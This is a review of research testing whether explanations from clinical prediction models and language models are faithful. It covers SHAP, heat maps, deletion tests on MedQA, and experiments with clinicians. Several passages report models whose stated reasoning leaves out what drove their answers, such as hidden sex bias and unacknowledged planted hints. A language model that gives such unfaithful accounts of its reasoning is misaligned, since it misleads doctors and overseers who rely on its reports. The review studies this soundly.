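They recommend running the model repeatedly with different values for the input being checked. In the earlier loose-sensor case, the software could recalculate the score with a breathing rate of 16 instead of 44. If the score fell below the alert threshold, staff would know that the alert depended on that one reading. This would answer the doctor's question more directly than a list of contributions.

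### Testing faithfulness

| Test | What researchers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing inputs | Replace the listed inputs and measure how far the score moves | A related input may hold the score up, or the replacement may create an unrealistic patient |
| Removing and retraining | Delete the listed inputs from all the data and train again | The result describes a new model |
| Randomising the model | Replace what the model learned with random numbers and check that the explanation changes | An explanation can depend on the model and still misreport it |
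| Planting a shortcut | Train a model on data with a known false clue and check that the explanation finds it | Real shortcuts may be fainter, or spread across the whole image |
| Comparing methods | Explain the same prediction in several ways | Methods may share an error, or differ because they answer different questions |

If a researcher blacks out part of a scan, the model's score may drop because its training images contained no black squares, whatever the square covered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, describes how such fixed replacements can distort results, which led researchers to develop more realistic ones. The size of the pieces removed also affects the outcome. In earlier work that the study reviews, Hooker and colleagues retrained models after removing the most highlighted features and found that several explanation methods did little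 better than random rankings.

Randomising a model's weights erases what it learned. If an explanation looks the same afterwards, it can't have depended on what the model learned. *RoentMod* (2025) describes studies in which heat maps stayed nearly identical after randomisation, which suggests that they traced features of the image, such as edges.

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know what a correct heat map should highlight. For example, they might add a small mark to the X-rays of sick patients, so that a model trained on them learns to rely on the mark. If the model does rely on it but the heat map highlights the lungs, the heat map is wrong. Shortcuts in real data aren't labeled. According to *RoentMod*, heat maps have exposed some visible ones, but only after experts reviewed large sets of images. *RoentMod* instead proposes editing an X-ray, for instance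 by adding signs of a disease, and checking how the model's output changes. However, the editing software may change more than the researcher intended.

The tests can also contradict one another, as the earlier lactate and blood pressure example showed. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight published criteria and traced the conflicts to differences in how the criteria interpret an explanation. Suppose a model adds 0.30 to a patient's risk for low blood pressure and 0.28 for raised lactate. Explanation A gives blood pressure 0.90 and lactate 0.10. Explanation B gives blood pressure 0.28 and lactate 0.30. If the tester removes only each explanation's top input, A does better, because removing blood pressure lowers the risk score more than removing lactate. Another criterion, called infidelity, squares the error in each predicted change. B does better on this one, because its numbers are both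 off by 0.02, while A's are off by 0.60 and 0.18.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right criterion depends on how people will use the explanation. Their case was letters that tell customers why a bank refused them credit. If the same is true of alerts, a screen that only stars the top measurements needs a test of their order, while a screen that shows percentages needs a test of the numbers.

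### Comparing explanations with what happened to patients

Two Australian studies from 2023 instead compared explanations with clinical events and expert knowledge. The main one, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), used records of adult ward patients at a Brisbane hospital from January 2016 to January 2018. Its models predicted whether a patient would set off the hospital's "red flag" deterioration alarm within eight hours. Their inputs were vital signs, statistics calculated from them, level of consciousness, age, sex and length of stay. The study also used children's inpatient records to predict readmission within 30 days.

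The researchers trained three kinds of model: logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs; gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees; and a neural network. They applied SHAP to the trees and the network. They also applied deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

The hospital's system had recorded which measurement, such as blood pressure, pulse or oxygen saturation, set off each alarm. For every correctly predicted alarm, Brankovic and colleagues checked whether the explanation's top factor was that measurement or a statistic derived from it. If several alarms followed a prediction, they used the first.

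| Model and method | Top factor matched the trigger | Administrative factor, such as length of stay, came first | Match when those cases are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 75–80% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 75–80% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | 75–80% |

Nearly all the difference between the methods comes from length of stay, which can never match a trigger. Excluding it leaves 63% of cases, and the figure for the trees rises from 48% to 76%.

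An explanation may be faithful despite a mismatch, because the trees may have relied on length of stay or predicted a change in one vital sign from another. To find out, researchers would have to change the length of stay and see whether the score moved. If most alarms on a ward came from low oxygen, an explanation that always listed oxygen would usually match, even if it was unfaithful.

The mismatch still matters for treatment, because a doctor who took the top factor to be the coming problem would have been wrong in at least a quarter of these cases, and in about half with the tree models. These were all true alerts. A false alarm has no later trigger to compare its explanation with, so the study can't show whether explanations of false alarms are better or worse.

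The methods often agreed on the most important factor but rarely on the next ones. For deterioration, all of them chose the same top factor in 84% of cases, the same top two in 20% and the same top three in less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top factor in 55% and on the top two in less than 1%. The 84% is hard to reconcile with the table. If one method put an administrative factor first for 37% of patients and another did so for 2.7%, they could agree on the top factor for at most about two-thirds of patients. The comparisons may have covered different groups.

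The second study, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), compared the rankings that SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition and the weights of a logistic regression gave across all patients, and described the agreement as generally poor to moderate. It used deterioration records from the same adult hospital and readmission records from Queensland Children's Hospital for 2015 to 2018. For deterioration, SHAP and the regression both put length of stay first and oxygen saturation second. Deep Taylor decomposition put level of consciousness first and oxygen flow second, and shared only two of its top five factors with SHAP. For readmission, all three put the number of previous hospital stays first.

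These rankings didn't all describe the same model. Regression weights describe only the regression, and deep Taylor decomposition works only on neural networks. Two models can use different inputs and both have faithful explanations, so disagreement between the rankings is weak evidence of error. Brankovic and colleagues also point to missing information, mistakes in the records and the close links between vital signs.

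*Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the trigger study, reports a match of 0.47 to 0.8 and concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment. The 2023 version had called the higher figures "potentially reliable and actionable". Both versions describe some uses for the explanations, such as helping a clinician who knows little about a patient or a developer who is looking for faults.

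### Newer tests on hospital records

In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by removing inputs. They used MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital records, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and trained three models for each task. They then compared six explanation methods with one that highlighted inputs at random, using about 1,000 patient samples per task. A method scored well if removing the inputs it marked as important changed the prediction a lot and removing those it marked as unimportant changed it little.

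LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares activity inside the network with a reference case, each did worse than random highlighting in three of the nine combinations. SHAP beat random highlighting in all nine but did worse than integrated gradients in seven. The best method, named Chefer after its inventor, works only on models that use attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of the patient's record against each other. It beat random highlighting in all six combinations where it could be used.

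A method that can do worse than random highlighting shouldn't be shown to clinicians unless it has been tested on the model in use. However, Fan and colleagues ran LIME with only 200 altered copies per patient, and it might do better with more. Doing better than random is also a minimal standard, and the methods could rank differently under another faithfulness criterion.

They recommend against SHAP and LIME for such models partly because both are slow. Explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take about 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. That is a serious obstacle to checking a whole hospital's predictions, but SHAP would take about eight seconds per patient, which would be acceptable for a single alert.

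### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Researchers often judge a heat map by whether it covers the disease that a radiologist has marked. But a model might detect pneumonia from something else in the image while the map happens to fall on the pneumonia. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) measured directly which parts of the image mattered by covering each square of a 16-by-16 grid in turn and recording how much the model's score changed. It then compared these changes with the heat map. On a scale where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation, the heat maps for two standard networks scored 0.20 and 0.14. The maps therefore contained a little information about the model.

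Heat maps from newer systems that take an image and answer in text may be worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether the heat maps overlapped the radiologist's box more than misplaced boxes did, whether they matched detailed outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every medical system of this kind in the study failed at least one test, while ordinary X-ray classifiers passed all three.

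*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) sets a firmer standard. Its benchmark uses edited images to confirm that the region marked by experts drives the model's prediction, and keeps only the cases where it does. Each heat map can then be checked against a known correct region. However, the benchmark leaves out cases where the model relied on something other than the disease, which is when a doctor would most need an accurate heat map.

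The most direct evidence on false alarms comes from *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026). They trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the findings the models flagged were false.

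On a set of 520 findings, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heat map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for one model and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists asked to mark one point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Both models passed the randomisation test, so the maps depended on what the models had learned.

Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether the maps could separate true flags from false ones. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, then calculated how often the map for a correct flag would be more concentrated than the map for a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the first model, the figure was 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the threshold, separated the flags better at every site, with figures from 0.61 to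 0.69. Adding the heat map to a confidence-based detector never improved it by more than about 0.01.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the first model's flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half would have cut that to 42.1%, and keeping only the half with the most chest-centred heat maps, to 50.3%. At the training hospital, choosing flags by their heat maps was slightly worse than keeping them all. So a rule for reading heat maps that works in one hospital could mislead staff in another.

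Chapagai and colleagues also show that for many common networks, a basic heat map called a class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the score. A doctor who sees a high score for pneumonia and then a bright patch on the lung may treat the patch as further evidence and so count the same evidence twice.

No radiologists read the heat maps in this part of the study, and concentration on the chest is a crude measure. It would miss a map that marks the wrong part of the lung, an error a radiologist might notice. But a map that simply highlights the chest gives little reason to believe the flag.

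## Computer tests of the reasons language models give

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which a doctor may find easier to follow than a heat map or a column of numbers. But the model generates those sentences as it does any other text, and they may not report what determined its answer. The answer might depend on a detail that the explanation leaves out, or on the model's memory of a similar case. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. The written reasoning can then influence the answer, but it may not.

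In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job. The model never mentioned sex in its explanations. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, citing the candidates' skills, traits and ages. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the other candidate's qualifications.

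Researchers can test a language model's stated reasons without seeing inside the model. They delete or change a fact in the question and ask again, much as they test feature rankings. If the answer depends on a fact that the explanation doesn't mention, the explanation has left out a real influence. If deleting a cited fact doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used that fact, but this is much weaker evidence.

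### Deleting the facts a model cites

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six language models on 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model answered a question and listed the main clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

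CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here C is the set of concepts that model m cites for question q, A(q) is the model's answer to the full question, and A(q∖c) is its answer after concept c is removed from the question.

In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and her mother took lithium and had an alcohol problem. Asked what doctors would most likely find next, GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts: the abnormal facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands. Removing any one of the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or underactive parathyroid glands changed the answer, but removing either of the other two did not, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60.

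GPT-4o-mini inferred the last two concepts, which are not findings in the case as the paper presents it, so it is unclear what could have been removed. The model also changed its answer when the researchers reworded the question without altering any clinical facts. Some of the answer changes counted as evidence of faithfulness may therefore have happened by chance.

Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts were necessary to the answer. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Scores were also lower when a model answered more consistently over ten repeats. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

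They made the same rewording check on every question, which gives a useful comparison.

| Model | Correct answers | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
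| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

For three of the six models, removing a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording did. Rewording alters the whole question, so it may be the more disruptive edit. Removing the same amount of unimportant text would be a better comparison, but the study didn't include one.

Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common overlap by 11%. Bolla and colleagues sensibly warn against treating a second model's agreement as confirmation. But the low overlap doesn't show that the models reasoned differently, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly.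 Lists may differ because a case contains more relevant facts than a short list can hold, or because a model words the same fact in several ways.

The six models are mostly small or old, but larger commercial models gave similar results in an earlier test. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model supported every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. When the researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

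Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they interpret as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But the models gave few wrong answers, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected, and accuracy fell by one to five percentage points. For ChatGPT, the published figures imply that deletions corrected about a third of the 8 wrong answers and spoiled about 5% of the 92 right ones. When a model has low confidence in an answer, almost any edit may change it. This could explain both why deletions changed wrong answers more often and why incorrect answers scored higher in the study by Bolla and colleagues.

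### When deleting one fact changes nothing

As in the earlier lactate and blood pressure example, a model can use a fact and still give the same answer without it. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of four findings: fever, cough, crackling sounds in the lungs and a shadow on the X-ray. If a patient has all four and the model lists them all as reasons, deleting any one leaves three, so the answer never changes and the score is 0 out of 4. If another patient has only a fever and a cough and the model lists both, deleting either one changes the answer, so the score is 2 out of 2. The model follows the same rule both times, and both explanations are faithful.

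Easy examination questions often contain several clues that point to the same answer. Bolla and colleagues classed 102 of their 150 questions as easy because most of the models answered them correctly. MiniMax's average score was 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, and the other models showed the same trend. Since most correct answers come from easy questions, the gap between 0.212 and 0.398 could arise even if the explanations were equally faithful. Bolla and colleagues report the effects of difficulty and correctness separately, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain among equally hard questions. They acknowledge that deleting a term can leave redundant clues.

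Other studies support this objection. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) estimates that 58% of models' written reasoning is redundant on easy questions and 34% on hard ones. *SELD* (2026) deleted key sentences from general texts that models used to answer questions. Even when the answer stayed the same, a more sensitive check distinguished the key deletion from a control deletion of equal length in 82.7% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A fact can therefore affect a model without changing its final answer.

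Doctors wouldn't always change their answers when a question is edited, either. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made edits to medical questions that seemed clinically important, such as changing "acute" to "chronic" or altering the patient's age. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them.

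For this reason, Xu and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the change. Averaged over 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning omitted the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since an explanation needn't mention a patient's new age if it makes no difference. Others are plainly wrong. When the researchers changed a question about acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, one model's reasoning was still about the acute form, an error that redundant clues in the question can't excuse.

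Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested newer models by removing one sentence at a time from their reasoning. On 486 medical questions, this changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. For two models that reason at length before answering, the figures were 24% (OpenAI's o4-mini) and 48% (the reasoning version of Grok-4).

Basu and Chakraborty reply mathematically to the redundancy objection. They argue that if a model has k separate lines of reasoning, each sufficient for the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most one, so at most 1/k of the steps should be necessary. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, only 0.1% of its steps were necessary. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that redundancy would require an implausible 1,000 or more lines of reasoning.

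The argument fails with just two lines of reasoning if either is enough to produce the answer. Removing a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer doesn't change and none of the steps is necessary. The formula also gives 1,000 as the largest possible number of lines, not the smallest.

Another of their experiments supports the redundancy objection. They wrote film reviews with a single clue or with conflicting clues, such as bad acting but a beautiful story. The share of Claude Opus's reasoning steps that were necessary rose from 3% with one clue to 35% with conflicting clues. Two other models showed smaller increases. Deletion tests may therefore be more informative for patients whose findings conflict, such as someone with a high lactate but no fever and a normal white cell count.

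Researchers can partly avoid the problem by deleting all the cited facts together. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two language models used the plans of 250 clinical trials to predict whether each trial would finish and how many people it would enrol. Deleting all the passages a model had cited moved its prediction in the expected direction for 68% to 74% of trials. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 23.3%, because a numerical prediction can move slightly without crossing from one answer to another. They suggest that cited evidence often matters, even if few individual facts are essential.

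### Influences that explanations leave out

Omissions are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness because the test first shows that something changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

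Something similar could happen in a hospital. Suppose a triage nurse writes "possible sepsis" in the notes, and a language model rates the patient as high risk because of those words. If its explanation cites only pulse and temperature, the doctor could be misled, as in the earlier gallbladder case. The experiment used blunt hints in examination questions, so it doesn't show how often a cautious phrase in a long record would change a model's answer.

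Matton and colleagues looked for omissions in the reasons models gave, without adding hints to the questions. They removed one piece of information at a time from 30 MedQA questions, collected 50 responses to each version and measured how much the mix of answers changed. This method can detect an influence too small to change the most common answer.

One question is about long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who collapses at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 means no effect, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor reading these explanations would have learned little about what determined the answers.

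Over all 30 questions, the correlation between a fact's effect and how often explanations mentioned it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect match. The explanations therefore contained some information about the real influences, but the estimates are uncertain, with a range of 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can fail when two facts are closely related.

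### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

A faithful explanation should help people predict how the model will respond to similar patients. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The tests used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including three medical ones on heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer.

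For example, a model might predict whether a man in his forties with chest pain has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second patient from the same dataset differs in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol. Another language model then tries to predict the first model's answer for the second patient, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

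gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The diabetes dataset had the highest average gain across models, at 43%.

This is compatible with the low scores in deletion tests. In the earlier pneumonia example, removing one of four findings doesn't change the answer, so a deletion test gives the explanation no credit. The explanation could still help someone predict the answer for a patient who lacks two or three of those findings.

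Faithfulness explains only part of the gains. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the original gain. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 31.7% instead of 35.9%. The unrelated model had no access to the original model's reasoning, so most of the benefit probably came from sensible statements about the case that any good model could make. The remaining difference was small but appeared in all five model families, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

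Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predicting models to the wrong answer. This happened in about 7% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. In the breast cancer cases, highly misleading explanations were 1.8 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The explanations apparently conveyed poorly how the models used that fact. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of the errors. The study tested whether explanations misled other models and did not test doctors.

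These cases resemble alerts more than exam questions do, because the model receives a short list of each patient's measurements and makes a yes-or-no prediction. A failure rate of 7% could be serious in a hospital that receives many alerts, especially if the misleading explanations look like the rest.

Developers could also ask a model what would have changed its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. In tests with tables of data, the changes that leading models described would nearly always have altered their answers, but were much larger than necessary. A doctor might therefore conclude that a patient was well past the alert threshold when a small change in one reading would have cancelled the alert.

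Models did much worse on exam questions. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the same six models and 150 questions for a harder task. The models had to make a small, plausible change to the case so that a particular different answer became correct. Only 25.3% of the attempts succeeded. In one successful attempt, a model raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. In one that failed, a model changed a patient with inflamed bowels from a man to a woman, which left the answer the same. Other language models judged whether the changes were plausible, and no clinician checked them.

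In both cases, somebody has to run the model again to check whether its statement is true. Alert software could do this before it displays the statement.

### Text that explains another model's score

Hospitals may use a language model to explain a score from a separate prediction model. If the language model receives only the patient's data and the score, it has no record of how the prediction model calculated that score. It can only write what would usually explain such a score.

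In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care and gave a small language model each patient's data and predicted risk. They then compared the factors in the language model's explanations with the three with the largest SHAP contributions. The average overlap was 17%, and in half the cases there was none.

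A second version worked in four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines. Its explanations scored much higher for use of guidelines (0.76 compared with 0.14) and slightly higher for plausibility, but their overlap with SHAP fell to 8%. The explanations seemed more medically sound, but they did not account for the score any better and may have done so less well. The comparison covers only 14 patients and one very small language model, and SHAP is an imperfect guide to what the prediction model used.

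Tests that compare explanations with medical knowledge could miss this problem. *T-FIX* (2025) assesses explanations of sepsis risk against criteria such as raised lactate. This measures whether an explanation is plausible, but an explanation could meet the criteria without naming anything that influenced the prediction. One criterion treats early orders for antibiotics or blood cultures as a sign of sepsis, because they show that a clinician suspects infection. An explanation that cites those orders would score well, although the alert might only reflect the clinician's suspicion.

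The language model does better when it receives the attributions as well as the patient's data. In *NEURON* (2026), texts written from SHAP values covered about 94% of the total contribution and scored 0.81 on a measure of how well they suited human readers, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP output alone. But such text is only as faithful as the attributions. If the SHAP values attribute part of a prediction to an input that the predictive model didn't use, the language model will convincingly present that input as a reason.

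There is still little evidence about explanations drawn from whole patient records. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed ways of testing clinical reasoning and found that faithfulness was covered least. They found only one clinical deletion study, by Afolabi and colleagues, which used multiple-choice questions. In a real record, the same finding may appear in several notes, and a later result may overturn an earlier one. Deleting a single mention would then reveal even less about whether the model had used the finding.

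## Experiments in which clinicians decide on written and image cases

Computer tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not whether a doctor would act on it. To find out, researchers ask clinicians to make decisions about scans or short written cases (vignettes) and vary what the software shows alongside them. No real patient is at risk, so researchers can make the advice wrong on purpose and count how many clinicians follow it.

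Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by giving clinicians the same advice with and without it. To measure the harm of a faithfulness error, they need to give every clinician the same advice, but give some an accurate explanation of what drove it and others a false one. Researchers have often made the first comparison but hardly ever the second.

### Wrong advice with and without an explanation

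In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause. They assessed two vignettes without a model and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

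Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with heat maps to 7.2 points better, so the maps could have prevented more than half of the drop in accuracy or none of it.

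One of the biased models rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. The experiment therefore tested whether an explanation that exposes a bad reason helps clinicians reject the advice, and found little sign that it does. It did not test explanations that conceal the bad reason.

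These heat maps were hard to use. A doctor can check a listed breathing rate at the bedside, as in the earlier loose-sensor example, but a coloured patch over a bone doesn't show that the model has responded to the patient's age, so the doctor has to work that out. A short sentence might have made this easier.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, used written explanations. They asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had graded 24 drugs for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and each clinician's score was the grade of the drug they chose. The recommendations were right twice as often as they were wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for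 whom guidelines recommend other drugs.

Each recommendation came with no explanation, an uninformative statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes, four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the prediction, or relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

| What clinicians saw | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
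|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 | 0.333–0.381 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 | 0.250–0.345 |
| Wrong recommendation, empty statement | 0.311 | 0.262–0.359 |
| Wrong recommendation, four facts about the patient | 0.262 | 0.214–0.310 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 | 0.277–0.376 |

Compared with scores without a recommendation, clinicians' scores fell by 0.059 when they got wrong advice with no explanation and by 0.095 when the wrong advice came with four facts. Only the scores with four facts were significantly lower. Most of that fall came from the wrong advice, and the remaining difference of 0.036 was not significant. The result is compatible with some harm from the explanation but doesn't establish it.

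The clinicians also followed the software much less than they could have. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with the software's help. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. An explanation is unlikely to increase overreliance among people who ignore the advice, so its effect might be larger where staff usually act on alerts. The recommendations were also simulated, so there was no model for the explanations to describe faithfully or unfaithfully.

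### Effects on doses, accuracy and confidence

Treatment for sepsis often has no agreed right answer, so *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions. In 16 cases each, 86 intensive care doctors set doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In some cases they had no advice. In others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, the doses suggested by the AI Clinician system, or those doses with a list of the factors that had most influenced them.

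The system's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. When the advice came with an explanation, the average shift was 85 millilitres an hour. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation had no measurable effect beyond that of the advice.

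This average could hide some effects. Nagendran and colleagues counted a 50-millilitre increase the same as a 50-millilitre decrease. If the list of factors persuaded some doctors and dissuaded others, the effects could cancel out. Several doctors did comment that the listed factors made no physiological sense. The experiment also can't show whether the explanation led to worse treatment, because there was no correct dose to compare with.

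Afterwards, the doctors rated how useful the explanations were. Trainees gave them an average of 2.22 out of 5 and consultants 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors had followed the explained advice, so a hospital that surveys its staff about explanations would learn little about how the explanations affect treatment.

Other experiments found that explanations changed confidence more than accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the software marked features that skin specialists already use to recognise melanoma. Clinicians trusted the software more and felt surer of their own diagnoses than when they had the same kind of support without explanations, but they were no more accurate.

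A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The extra 0.8 points were a net gain, since 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heat maps became wrong. The review contrasts these results with the favourable ratings that doctors tend to give heat maps in questionnaires.

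### Different kinds of explanation

Some researchers have compared different types of explanation. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the image that supposedly supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a statement that the software had found the two images similar.

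When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the boxes and 85.3% with the example images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with the boxes and 26.1% with the example images, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The boxes also led physicians to settle on the software's answer faster, whether or not that answer was right.

Wrong advice clearly led to much worse decisions here, but we can't tell how much the explanations contributed, because every physician saw one. The experiment shows only that boxes helped more than example images when the advice was right. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand, so the boxes were probably more precise than the heat maps a real model would produce.

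In *Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, each judged 80 chest X-rays. A model suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. The images came in four blocks of 20: one with only the suggestion, one that added a heat map, one that added a written explanation, and one that added both.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically accurate, regardless of whether the model's suggestion was right. In one case, the software wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated the explanation highly. Such an explanation can describe real features of the X-ray and still support the wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues also distinguish this kind of accuracy from faithfulness, which they did not measure.

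Across all images, the four displays led to similar accuracy. Differences appeared when the researchers separated right and wrong suggestions:

- When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone.
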